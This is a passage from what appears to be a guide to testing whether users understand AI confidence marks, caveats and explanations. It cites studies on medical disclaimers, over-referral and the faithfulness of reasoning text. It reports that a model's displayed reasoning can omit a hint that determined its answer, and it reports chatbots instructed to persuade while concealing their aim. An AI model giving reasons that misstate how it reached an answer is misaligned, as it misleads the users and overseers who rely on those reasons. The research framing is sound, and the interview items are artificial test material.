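| Question | Correct | Acceptable | Incorrect | Dangerous misreading |
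|---|---|---|---|---|
| "According to the screen, what part of Sam's answer, if any, could be wrong? Why do you say that?" | The main advice | "Any of it" or "the whole thing" | Only the details, or 15% of the content | Nothing could be wrong |
| "Imagine 100 answers from the assistant, all marked 85% confident. In about how many would the main advice be wrong? How did you decide?" | About 15, because that many answers would be wrong | 10 to 20, with a similar reason | 85, or 15 with a reason about parts of an answer | None or hardly any |
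| "What, if anything, does the mark tell Priya about whether someone has checked her answer? Why do you say that?" | Nothing | "It doesn't say" | 85% of it has been checked | Someone, or the assistant itself, has checked it |

The follow-up matters most for the question about 100 answers. Almost anyone can subtract 85 from 100, including people who think that 15% of each answer is wrong or that 15% of it did not come from the leaflet. People with either misunderstanding should not get credit for saying "15". Someone who says that the main advice could be wrong but can't give a number may understand the mark but struggle with percentages. The separate numeracy questions can help show whether this is so.

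Interviewers should ask the questions in the order shown, because the question about 100 answers mentions wrong advice and, if asked first, would give away the answer to the question about Sam. Similarly, they shouldn't mention that someone might have checked an answer unless the participant does first. If the designers add "about 15 in 100 answers with this mark give wrong advice" to the screen, participants could copy the number. Interviewers could then ask about 100 answers marked 70%, for which the correct reply is about 30.

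## Testing caveats and disclaimers

A caveat can matter a great deal to one user and not at all to another. For example, a medicines assistant might warn that its answer is based only on what the user has typed. A user with kidney disease who hasn't mentioned it badly needs that warning, but one who mentioned the disease in the question can ignore the warning.

For the caveat to help, the screen has to show it, and the user has to notice it, understand it and work out whether it applies to them. Each stage loses some people:

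share of users helped = shown × noticed × understood × applied

Each term is the share of people who complete a stage, out of those who completed the one before. Suppose every screen shows the caveat, 40% of users notice it, 94% of those understand it, and 80% of those apply it correctly to themselves. The caveat then helps 0.40 × 0.94 × 0.80, or 30% of users. Perfectly clear wording would raise this only to 32%, but doubling the number of people who notice the caveat would raise it to 60%.

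A label comprehension study measures only understanding. Catlin and Brass point out that when the text is in view, each question prompts participants to look back at it. People who would otherwise never have looked at the caveat therefore find it. Questions about Sam also can't show whether participants would realise that a caveat applied to their own health.

### How often chatbots give caveats

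If designers print the caveat on every screen, they can check the first stage by looking. Some products show it much less often. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) describes a university chatbot that warned about false answers on its login page but not in the chat, whereas ChatGPT kept a warning below the prompt box.

When a model writes its own caveats, designers have to sample its answers to find out how often the caveats appear. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Questions about medication safety had the lowest rate,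 at 2.5% across all years.

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is a weak starting point for a trend. But disclaimers also fell between two Google models, from 57.2% of answers with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A company that replaced the older model with the newer one would have lost nearly all its disclaimers without anyone deciding to remove them.

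*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental-health questions from 41 models and found such disclaimers in 11% of them, rising to 21% for questions about medication. Twenty-one models gave a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91%. There was no clear trend from older to newer models. The 11% doesn't show that disclaimers have recovered since 2025, because the two studies used different questions, models and scoring. Both also bypassed the companies' own apps, which may display a permanent disclaimer.

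Advice to see a professional is much more common. Flathers and colleagues found it in 85% of answers, and in 95% when the question came from a patient or a caregiver. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) found it in 97% of 908 answers to real patients' questions. Sharma and colleagues deliberately didn't count such advice as a disclaimer. A company could therefore truthfully report that its model gives caveats in almost every answer or in hardly any, depending on whether it counts this advice. Even with a definition, people disagree about whether an answer recommends a professional. The human coders who checked a sample for Flathers and colleagues agreed on only 77% of answers.

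### Measuring whether people notice

To measure whether people notice a caveat, testers can give them an unrelated reason to use the screen. For the medicines assistant, they could ask participants to find out which painkiller Sam should buy and let them read for as long as they like. They would then take the screen away and ask, "What, if anything, did the screen tell you about what the answer leaves out?" The comprehension questions would draw attention to the caveat, so testers ask them afterwards, with the screen back in view.

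Asking people whether they saw a particular notice is less reliable. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their minds about a policy. One group saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI before and during the conversation, and 97.8% of them recalled it. But 29.5% of the control group, who saw no label, also remembered one.

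Testers can treat the control group's 29.5% as a guessing rate and apply the usual correction. This makes little difference for the prominent label, where 97.8% becomes (0.978 − 0.295)/(1 − 0.295), or 97%. If only half the participants had seemed to remember a fainter label, the correction would give 29%, whereas testers without a control group would have estimated 50%.

Ratings of a disclaimer's influence are even harder to interpret. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate how much the disclaimers on short passages had influenced them. The average was 3.40 out of 5 for disclaimers in bold type and 3.12 for passages with no disclaimer, so people were willing to rate the influence of a disclaimer they had not seen. The sample was small, and the placement of the disclaimer had no reliable effect.

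*See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) used eye tracking, which doesn't depend on memory, with 60 high-school students in Henan, China. The students looked at social-media posts with no AI label, a simple label or a more detailed one. The simple label increased both attention to replies written by AI bots and trust in the bots. The detailed label reduced engagement overall. On the bots' replies, students saw the detailed label's extra text only if they moved the pointer over the label.

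People can look at a caveat without taking it in, so eye tracking works best alongside the recall question. Eye tracking can still reveal a badly placed caveat. Catlin and Brass cite eye-tracking studies in which consumers spent less time looking at a drug's warnings than at other parts of the package, such as the brand name.

### Standing notices and specific caveats

Most people already believe the standing notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes". *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults, in which 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes and only 2% said it never does. People would probably do very well on a test of whether they understand the notice. But it doesn't help them decide which answers to check, because it is the same for every answer, as it would be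 if an assistant marked every answer "75% confident".

A caveat such as "I don't know what else you take" concerns a particular answer and implies a remedy. The user can type in their other medicines or ask a pharmacist who has the list. Respondents in the survey by Kelley and colleagues preferred practical advice. They liked reminders to check the results but disliked statements that AI makes mistakes. Some wanted to know how to check or what percentage of answers were wrong.

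The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr is the best evidence that specific information about a chatbot can reduce its influence on people's attitudes even when a general AI label doesn't. Without a label, the chatbot shifted attitudes by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With the AI label, the shift was 13.1 points, which was not reliably different. A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim. Their attitudes shifted by 6.3 points. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information.

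This study tested persuasion, and a caveat about missing medical facts might work differently. The researchers also couldn't tell which part of the longer disclosure made the difference. A smaller shift in attitude doesn't necessarily show better judgement, because the chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, and some of its arguments may have been good reasons for people to change their minds.

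Some caveats increase trust. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on AI-written scientific texts. In the third, a basic disclaimer made no difference, but participants rated the text as more credible after reading about either AI's limitations or its strengths. One of Todkar's respondents said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information.

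As with confidence marks, someone can fully understand a caveat and still trust the system more for including it, so a rise in trust doesn't show that the caveat has failed. But the extra trust could lead them to forget what the answer leaves out.

Changes in reliance are also hard to interpret. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to solve two logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test and to estimate the number of beans or sweets in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong, and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model "may not have complete information about your context".

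On the logic puzzles, people who saw the reminder were better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice than people who didn't. The reminder brought no such improvement on the jars. A logic puzzle has no personal context for the model to miss, so participants can't have benefited by applying the caveat literally. Perhaps the reminder made them look again, which helps more with a puzzle because they can check the argument, whereas they can't empty the jar to check an estimate.

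### What repetition does

Participants in that experiment saw the reminder at most four times, whereas a regular user might see it thousands of times. Bo and colleagues expect people to become desensitised to it, but their study was too short to test this, as were the other experiments with AI disclaimers described here.

According to *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), most quantitative studies have found that people dismiss computer security notifications more often than they should. Some researchers attribute this to habituation, in which people respond less to a notification after seeing it often, and others to misunderstanding. For AI caveats, testing both comprehension and recall can help separate these explanations. If people explain a caveat correctly when asked to read it but can't recall it after ordinary use, clearer wording is unlikely to solve the problem.

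For the medicines assistant, testers could have one group ask 20 questions over a week. The first 19 answers would carry the usual caveat and the last a new one, such as "I don't know what else you take". A second group would see the new caveat on their first answer. If 60% of the second group recalled it and only 25% of the first did, repeating the usual caveat would have lowered recall of the new one by 35 percentage points.

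A single answer can also contain many caveats. *MIRA* (2026), a benchmark for medical answers, scores them from 1 (no disclaimers) to 5 (dominated by disclaimers), with a 2 for a single brief disclaimer at the end. More warnings don't necessarily make an answer safer. Catlin and Brass point out that highlighting one warning on a drug label may draw attention away from the others.

### Too little caution and too much

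Some readers of drug labels take "do not use" to mean "ask a doctor". People using an AI assistant could make a similar mistake by treating a caveat that rules out an answer as a routine suggestion to check it. Suppose the assistant tells someone that they can take ibuprofen, but adds that the answer doesn't take kidney disease into account. If they have kidney disease, they still have no usable answer, but they might conclude that ibuprofen is probably fine and that they should mention it at their next appointment.

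Routine referrals may encourage this habit. In a study by Reis and colleagues, four models each answered 227 patient questions. Of these questions, 77 were of low urgency, meaning that online advice was enough to begin with, and they produced 308 answers. Only 30 of all 908 answers contained no referral, so at least 278 of the 308 low-urgency answers (90%) contained one. Some sensibly told people to see a doctor only if the symptoms persisted, but three of the four models mostly gave low-urgency patients an unconditional referral.

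Almost every answer contained some kind of referral, so the strength of the wording was more informative than the presence of a referral. For every model, at most 10% of the answers that told people to seek help urgently were for low-urgency questions. A test could therefore check whether users can distinguish "make an appointment" from "go now".

The opposite mistake is to conclude from any caveat that the answer is useless. This blanket caution has drawbacks. Reis and colleagues warn that cautious referrals could lead to overuse of health services, and a user who can't get an appointment may go without a suitable treatment.

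### Telling a working caveat from a decorative one

One objection is that companies write caveats to shift liability to their users. Reis and colleagues take the prevalence of disclaimers as a sign that developers know their legal risk, and the law gives developers reason to be careful. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) points out that malpractice law determines who is responsible for a clinician's harmful advice, but that no equivalent covers a chatbot. In the United States, it is unsettled whether platforms' immunity for users' posts extends to chatbot answers. In May 2026, a court in Munich ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about certain publishers that had appeared in its AI-written search summaries. The ruling is preliminary and concerns reputations, not health.

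A caveat written to protect a company can still inform users, so testers should look at its effect. They can ask two groups the same comprehension questions and show the caveat to only one. If 92% answer correctly with the caveat and 90% without it, the caveat adds little, because nearly everyone knew or guessed the answer anyway. If the rates are 92% and 35%, the caveat is informing people. The rate with the caveat is the same in both cases, so the test needs the group without it. Repeating the comparison after people browse freely would show whether the caveat still informs them when no interviewer directs them to it.

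A good result might also help the company in court, since the company could argue that an injured user had been properly warned. That argument would be weak if the company had tested only whether people understood the caveat and most users never noticed it.

### Two questions for the medicines assistant

Both questions are about the caveat that the assistant has only what the user types. Participants see each person's screen, including the "Why this answer" panel, which lists kidney disease among the facts behind Omar's answer but not Leila's.

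| Question | Correct | Acceptable | Incorrect | Dangerous misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Leila has kidney disease. She typed only 'Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?' and the assistant answered yes. According to the screen, does the answer allow for her kidney disease? Why do you say that?" | No, because she didn't type it | "No, it doesn't know about that" | No, because AI is always unreliable | Yes, or "it would have warned her" |
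| "Omar has kidney disease. He typed 'I have kidney disease. What can I take for a headache?' and the assistant suggested paracetamol. According to the screen, does the answer allow for his kidney disease? Why do you say that?" | Yes, because he typed it | "Yes, it lists his kidney disease" | No, because the assistant never knows about people's health | Yes, because it has his medical records |

A participant who distrusts every answer will say no both times and get Omar's question wrong, while one who trusts every answer will say yes both times and get Leila's wrong. Testers should therefore report how many people get both questions right, as well as the rate for each. If 94% get each question right, between 88% and 94% get both right, depending on how many people get both wrong.

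Neither question asks whether Leila or Omar should trust the answer. With an 85% mark on the screen, Omar might reasonably check with a pharmacist, and a participant who says so should still get credit for recognising that the assistant had the relevant fact. Half the participants should answer Leila's question first and half Omar's, because the contrast between the two questions could give away the point.

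The pass mark could be higher for Leila's question (90%) than for Omar's (80%), because misunderstanding hers could lead to kidney damage, while misunderstanding his would more likely lead to an unnecessary trip to the pharmacy.

To test whether people apply the caveat to themselves, interviewers could then invite participants to ask the assistant a question of their own. Afterwards, participants would list their illnesses and medicines and say which ones the answer took into account. Testers would compare these responses with what each person had typed. This part has to come last so that it doesn't bias participants' other answers.

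## Testing explanations and displayed reasoning

An explanation gives people more to interpret than a confidence mark or a caveat does. It usually covers one part of how a system reached its answer, and readers may draw conclusions about the rest. Testers can detect these conclusions only by asking about what the explanation leaves out.

### Five explanations of one loan decision

Suppose an AI system scores applicants for a higher credit limit from 0 to 100, and the lender approves anyone who gets 50 or more. Xuan and colleagues used this scenario in their research. An applicant called Alex scores 31. These are five ways to explain the result, with invented figures:

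| Kind of explanation | What Alex might see | What it tells him | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | "Credit used: −15 points. On-time payments: 0. Other factors: −4." | How far each factor moved his score from the average applicant's 50 | What would happen if he changed a factor |
| Counterfactual | "If you had used 40% of your credit and paid 95% of bills on time, you would have scored 50." | One set of changes that would have been enough | Which factors mattered most to the 31 |
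| Curve for a single feature | A line showing his score at different rates of on-time payment | How his score would change if only that factor changed | How much the factor contributed to the 31 |
| Cited source | A link to the lender's credit policy | Where he can check a claim | Whether the system relied on the policy |
| Reasoning text | Several paragraphs that weigh up his record step by step | An argument for the decision | Whether those steps produced the decision |

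In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) list what ten kinds of explanation convey and omit. They point out that telling people about every omission would overwhelm them. Designers therefore need to find out which gaps people fill in wrongly.

Feature importance and single-feature curves are especially easy to confuse. In the simplest scoring systems, each factor adds or subtracts points in proportion to its value. Say that each percentage point of credit used lowers the score by 0.3, and each percentage point of bills paid on time raises it by 0.8. A factor's contribution to Alex's score is then

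contribution = points per unit × (Alex's value − average value)

Alex uses 90% of his credit and the average applicant uses 40%, so credit use contributes −0.3 × (90 − 40), or −15 points. He pays 90% of his bills on time, the same as the average applicant, so on-time payment contributes zero points, even though its curve is steeper.

Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people, all of whom tried to work out from curves which factors had mattered most. One reasoned that on-time payment must have mattered most because its curve was the steepest. All nine also assumed that one applicant's curves would apply to other applicants. Seven thought the factors in a counterfactual must be the most important.

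Four people used a feature-importance chart to work out how a factor should change. One argued that three factors had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". If Alex followed this reasoning, he would use more of his credit and lower his score further.

Showing the interviewees all three explanations together did not reliably correct these mistakes. Some people stuck with the explanation they found most intuitive and took any apparent match with the other two as confirmation.

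### Understanding, prediction and faithfulness

Researchers ask three questions about explanations, and each needs its own test. One is whether people understand the explanation. Alex understands his if he can say that his credit use lowered his score by 15 points and that the chart doesn't show what would happen if he used more or less credit.

Another test is whether people can predict what the system will do. Testers show people new applicants and ask which ones the system will approve. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues asked people to work out the output of simple models and found that they did best with decision tables. In 2019, Lage and colleagues also asked people how a model's output would change if its inputs changed.

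People can predict well without understanding the explanation. Anyone might guess that missed payments lower a credit score. If the lender rejects 80% of applicants, someone who always predicts rejection will be right 80% of the time. If people guess right 80% of the time when they don't know the answer, a score of 86% means that they knew it for only 30% of applicants. People can also predict well with a wrong idea of the system, as some of the best predictors did in the graph experiment by Baer and colleagues.

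People can also understand an explanation perfectly and still predict badly, because it may not contain enough information. A chart of what affected Alex's score does little to help people predict anyone else's. A prediction test is most useful when the explanation is meant to teach people how the system behaves in general. Testers should include a comparison group that sees no explanation, to measure how well people predict using common sense alone.

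An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the system produced its answer. Faithfulness, like calibration, is a property of the system, so interviews with readers cannot establish it.

### Clear explanations and confident mistakes

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, 200 people in Britain judged statements about AI systems that predicted the risk of disease. The researchers used simple models with fully visible workings, so they knew the explanations were faithful. Each person saw four kinds of explanation: a chart of how important each factor was overall, a map of how two factors changed one person's result, a counterfactual, and the full model.

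For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it showed and one about something it left out, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One statement of the second kind was that raising someone's insulin and body-mass index would raise their predicted risk. The importance chart showed how much these factors mattered, but not whether they raised or lowered the predicted risk. Someone might agree with the statement because of what they know about health, but the chart didn't support it.

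On statements about what the explanations showed, people were right 85% of the time for the map, 68% for the chart, 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the full model. On the out-of-scope statements, they did best with the counterfactual, but only 39% were right. Choosing at random would give 33%.

The researchers concluded that explanations which are easier to understand are also easier to over-interpret. Counterfactuals fit this pattern, because people understood them less well than the chart or the map but were better at recognising their limits. The full model fits it less well, because people understood it least but were not reliably better at recognising its limits than those of the chart or the map. The statements also differed between explanations, and some may simply have been harder than others.

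The evidence is clearer that understanding what an explanation shows doesn't protect people from over-interpreting it. For all four kinds of explanation, people did worse on the out-of-scope statements. Those who scored well on what the explanations showed were not reliably better at recognising what was missing. A test that covered only what the explanations showed would have missed this over-interpretation.

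When a statement was about something in the explanation, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't. On the out-of-scope statements, the people who were wrong were more confident, although the difference was statistically reliable only for the importance chart and the full model. An interviewer therefore shouldn't treat a confident answer as a sign of understanding.

### The ten-question test

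In September 2026, Xuan and colleagues published a test that measures both kinds of understanding. They analysed answers from 316 people on Prolific, most of whom had little knowledge of AI. About half saw feature-importance charts for loan applicants like Alex, and the rest saw single-feature curves. After studying two sample applicants, everyone answered five questions about each of two new applicants. Every question included the option "Cannot tell from this explanation".

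Both groups answered essentially the same questions, but the correct answers depended on the explanation:

| Question, in shortened form | Feature importance | Single-feature curves |
|---|---|---|
| Which two factors had the biggest impact on the score? | Answerable | Cannot tell |
| Did this factor contribute positively or negatively? | Answerable | Cannot tell |
| If this factor increased, would the score rise or fall? | Cannot tell | Answerable |
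| What could the applicant change to score 50? | Cannot tell | Answerable |
| Does the pattern hold for other applicants? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

With two applicants, this gave each person four answerable questions and six whose right answer was "cannot tell".

A third of the participants saw only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. Another third could also question a chatbot about the sample applicants. If they asked for something outside the explanation's scope, the chatbot said so and explained why. For the final third, the chatbot did the same and then showed a different explanation that did contain the answer. Nobody could use the chatbot during the test itself. The table shows the average share of correct answers:

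| Help before the test | Feature importance, answerable | Feature importance, "cannot tell" | Curves, "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot explains the limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot explains the limits and shows a better explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Without help, people recognised very few of the limits. On out-of-scope questions about the importance chart, they scored 28.7%. Random choice would score about 28%, because two of the three kinds of question had four options and the other had three. For the curves, people scored below chance, which suggests that the curves led them towards particular wrong answers. Ordinary users might do even worse, because the introduction had told everyone in the study that the quiz was about whether the chart gave them enough information.

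The improvement with the full chatbot was large, at 37 points for the chart and 44 for the curves. Scores on the answerable questions also rose, so people weren't just learning to say "cannot tell" to everything. Reporting scores on answerable and unanswerable questions separately is useful because someone who chose "cannot tell" every time would get 60% of this test right without looking at the explanation.

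Some of the improvement probably came from coaching. The instructions told people with a chatbot to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show, and suggested questions close to those in the test. They also had to ask several questions about each sample applicant, and spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for people without help. No group had a chatbot that answered questions without mentioning limits, so the study can't separate the effect of the warnings from that of extra practice. Real users would rarely prepare so thoroughly. Even with this help, people missed more than a third of the limits.

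The researchers also used a language model to classify the questions in the chatbot logs, and estimated that 77.5% were outside the explanation's scope. Designers could collect such questions from early users and turn the most dangerous ones into test items, instead of guessing which gaps people will try to fill.

### Why drug-label tests don't need "cannot tell" questions

Drug-label researchers base their questions on the list of communication objectives, so the label contains the answer to every question. Participants can say "I don't know", but this is never the right answer.

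This works because a drug has a fixed set of approved uses. For questions beyond those uses, the label can refer buyers to a doctor or pharmacist. Buyers may still infer too much from a label, and a few out-of-scope questions might improve drug-label tests too. But the label is meant to tell people how to use a drug safely, and its makers can add a missing instruction.

An AI explanation has a less definite purpose. Alex may want to know why the system rejected him, what he should change, or whether it treats everyone the same way. A feature-importance chart covers only the first question, and nothing in its design indicates this. Answering the others would require more explanations, which people may also misinterpret.

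An "I don't know" option doesn't solve this problem, because people who choose it are only admitting that they haven't found the answer. Someone who chooses "cannot tell from this explanation" is making a correct and testable claim that the explanation doesn't contain the answer. A test for an AI explanation should therefore offer both options.

### Whether people can follow reasoning text

Reasoning models, which write out steps before answering, seem to offer the fullest explanation. In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could understand this text by asking 18 participants to summarise the model's strategy, find the step where it became confident, and estimate how much of the text it used to check its work. Participants answered more accurately and found the task less demanding with interactive diagrams than with the raw text.

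The diagrams had an advantage on at least one question because they displayed the share of steps in each phase, including checking. More importantly, all these questions were about the content of the text. Felder and colleagues did not claim that the text accurately described the computation behind it, so a reader could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about why the model gave its answer.

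Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people could identify which steps in a model's reasoning had influenced later ones. They recruited 80 native English speakers with university degrees and offered bonuses for good scores. Each person answered 50 questions about models' solutions to simple arithmetic problems. For each question, participants saw a marked target sentence and had to choose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would have led the model to write something substantially different in place of the target. As a hint, they saw the beginning of what the model would have written instead.

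The researchers found the right answers by experiment. They deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the target sentence again. The model always chose the most probable word, so random variation couldn't change the result. Another AI model rated how similar the old and new sentences were on a ten-point scale. A score of 2 or below meant the deleted sentence had influenced the target, and 8 or above meant it hadn't. The researchers left out the cases in between. They checked 200 ratings by hand and found no errors.

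One problem asked how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence, the model began to plan what it should find first. The obvious but wrong choice was the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

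On average, people got 29% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. After correcting for guessing, they knew the answer to about 5% of the questions. The best participant scored 48%. Taking longer over a question didn't reliably help, and neither did a background in science or familiarity with reasoning text. Even on the 25 questions where at least half the participants chose the same answer, that answer was right only 40% of the time.

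### How far the result reaches

Levy and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, two openly available Chinese models from 2025 that are now old. People scored much higher on DeepSeek's text (37.8%) than on Qwen's (20.9%). Newer models might be easier or harder to follow, so a company would have to repeat the test with its own models.

School arithmetic may also be an unusually hard case for readers trying to identify the influential steps. The models solved all of these problems correctly and probably didn't need most of the text they wrote. In September 2026, Du, Hoyle and colleagues reported in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that solutions to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one step that affected the model's final answer. Solutions to easy problems, including ones from the same collection, were less likely to contain such a step. Readers may find it easier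 to identify the influential steps when some of them matter more.

The biggest limitation is how the experiment defines influence. James's sprint distance was in the original question, so the model could still use it after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. A participant who chose that sentence had correctly identified what logically supported the target, and was wrong only about which sentence had led the model to write it. The experiment therefore shows that following the argument in reasoning text is a poor guide to what caused each sentence, but not that people can't follow the argument.

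Du and colleagues used a definition of a consequential step that is closer to what most readers care about. They stopped a model after each step, let it finish 50 times from there, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. A step was consequential if it clearly changed that share by more than 10 percentage points. In one solution, the model began two sentences by questioning whether there was an error. The first made no difference, but the second led the model to a mistake in its coordinates and raised the chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

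They then asked language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. Even judges trained for the task did badly when the solution was correct. Only 8% to 16% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, whereas measurement error would have limited even a perfect judge to about 72%. When the solution was wrong, the figure was 55% to 60%, perhaps because an obvious mistake is easier to spot than a good idea.

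The judges were AI models, so the experiment doesn't directly measure human understanding. The text also came from small models working on mathematics. Still, the experiment makes two objections to the earlier study less convincing, because the AI judges had the same difficulty as human readers, and the difficulty remained when influence was defined as an effect on the final answer.

Information about which reasoning steps matter may exist in the model even when the displayed text doesn't show it. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that a model can still reach the right answer without most of the steps in its mathematical reasoning. Signals in the model's internal activity accurately identified the most important steps, but users see only the text.

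### When people understand an unfaithful explanation

*State over Tokens* (2025) describes reasoning text as plausible but not reliably faithful. The text often gives a convincing account of how the model reached its answer, but the model may have reached it another way. A common check is to add a hint to the question, such as "An expert thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B but its reasoning text never mentions the expert, the text has left out something that affected the answer.

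Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 accounts of personal conflicts and asked it to judge whether the writer was in the wrong. The model gave the hinted answer 37% of the time without the hint and 95% of the time with it. Adding the hint also reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. In most cases, then, the hint had determined the answer before the model wrote its reasons. Even a response that mentioned the hint could consist entirely of steps that made no difference to the answer.

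An inaccurate explanation can mislead people even if they understand it. Suppose the lender's chart says that Alex lost 15 points for his credit use, but the system marked him down for his postcode. Alex understands the chart, spends a year paying off his card, and is rejected again. Someone who ignored the chart would have avoided that wasted effort. As with an inaccurate confidence mark, a high comprehension score would only show that the lender had succeeded in conveying false information.

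The medicines assistant's designers can test its "Why this answer" panel much as Levy and colleagues tested sentences. They could take 200 answers where the panel lists a fact the user typed, delete that fact from each question, and run the question again several times. If the panel lists Sam's blood-pressure tablets as a reason to avoid ibuprofen, the advice should usually change when the tablets are deleted from his question. If it stays the same, the tablets may not have been the reason.

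This test can also make a faithful panel look wrong. If Sam has kidney disease and takes blood-pressure tablets, either fact might be enough to rule out ibuprofen, so deleting only one would leave the advice unchanged even though both were good reasons. The designers should therefore also delete all the listed facts together, and have a pharmacist review cases where the advice still doesn't change.

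If the panel fails, rewording it to improve comprehension would make matters worse. The designers could instead change how the assistant produces its reasons, or stop presenting those reasons as the cause of the answer. An argument can be useful even if it isn't a record of how the system reached its conclusion. Anyone can check that three sessions of three 60-metre sprints make 540 metres, whichever sentence led the model to say so, and Sam can look up the warning in the ibuprofen leaflet whether or not the assistant relied on it.

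A heading such as "Reasons you can check" would then be more accurate than "Why this answer". With the new heading, testers would also need to find out whether people still took the reasons for a record of how the assistant decided. This solution suits facts that users can look up. It is less suitable for a long chain of pharmacological reasoning, which most customers can't check.

### Two questions for the medicines assistant

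The following questions assume the panel has passed the faithfulness test. The panel lists Sam's blood-pressure tablets as a reason for the advice and cites the ibuprofen leaflet. For each question, participants choose "yes", "no", "the screen doesn't say" or "I don't know", and then give their reason. The first question is in scope and the second is out of scope.

| Question | Correct | Acceptable | Incorrect | Dangerous misreading |
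|---|---|---|---|---|
| "According to the screen, did Sam's blood-pressure tablets affect the advice? Why do you say that?" | Yes, because the panel lists them as a reason | "Yes, it's about taking the two together" | The screen doesn't say | No, it warns everyone about ibuprofen, so he can ignore it |
| "Sam wonders whether he could take ibuprofen if he stopped his blood-pressure tablets. According to the screen, would that be safe? Why do you say that?" | The screen doesn't say, because its reasons are only about his present situation | "It doesn't say, so he should ask his doctor" | No, because the screen says he needs the tablets | Yes, because the tablets were the only problem |

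Both questions have the same options, so "the screen doesn't say" doesn't stand out as the answer to the second. A participant who always chooses it will get the first wrong. Interviewers should ask the questions in this order because the second suggests that the tablets matter.

The second question is difficult to score. Many people will say "no" because they know that stopping prescribed tablets can be dangerous. This is sensible, but it doesn't show that they understood the limits of the explanation, and they might have no such knowledge about a less familiar medicine. Scorers should count "no" as incorrect but record it separately from "yes", which is the dangerous answer. If 65% of participants say that the screen doesn't answer the question, 33% say "no" and 2% say "yes", the message fails a 90% pass mark, but very few people are likely to stop their tablets because of it.

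The question could also give someone the idea of stopping their own tablets, so at the end of the interview the interviewer should tell participants not to stop or change a prescribed medicine because of anything in the test.

After a poor result, the designers might add a sentence to the panel, such as "This does not tell you what is safe if you stop a medicine." The second question would then be covered by the text on the screen, so testers would need a new question that goes beyond that text. They could ask whether Sam's sister, who takes different blood-pressure tablets, should follow the same advice.

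## Redesigning and testing again

A low comprehension rate shows that a message has failed but not how to fix it. Wrong answers are more useful for deciding what to change, so interviewers write them down word for word.

### Learning from wrong answers

The makers of Opill changed its cancer warning between studies. Version F of the label, used in the actual use study, told anyone who had ever had cancer not to take the pill. Version G, used in the label comprehension study, limited "do not use" to breast cancer and had a separate line advising people who had ever had "any cancer" to ask a doctor first.

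Interviewers asked participants whether a woman who had had breast cancer could use Opill, and what the label said about it. The company reported that 88% understood the warning, but FDA reviewers reread the responses and lowered the figure to 84%. The pass mark was 90%. The FDA published 19 of the wrong answers. Most of the people who gave them said that she shouldn't use it, but then pointed to the wrong line. One said, "It is not okay. She has to talk to her doctor first."

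Reading skill doesn't explain the mistake. People with limited literacy did almost as well as the others (83% vs. 84%), and girls aged 11 to 14 did much better than adults (96% vs. 79%). A more likely cause is that two lines with different advice both applied to the woman, since breast cancer is also "any cancer". Larger type wouldn't solve that. During development, the FDA had suggested changing the second line to "other types of cancer", which would have left only one line that applied to her. The company didn't adopt the suggestion, so its effect wasn't tested.

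Sorting wrong answers by cause also shows which problem to fix first. In the naloxone study, 134 people failed the combined measure of checking the person, giving a dose and calling 911. According to the FDA, 96 of them left out the 911 call or delayed it. Another 18 didn't mention checking the person, 13 didn't mention giving a dose, and 7 gave the dose before checking.

Even mistakes about the same step can need different fixes. Of the people who failed the step "call 911 immediately", 25 never mentioned 911, and a more prominent instruction might have helped them. Another 44 would have called only under certain conditions, and they needed wording that ruled out waiting, such as "Call 911 now, even if the person wakes up".

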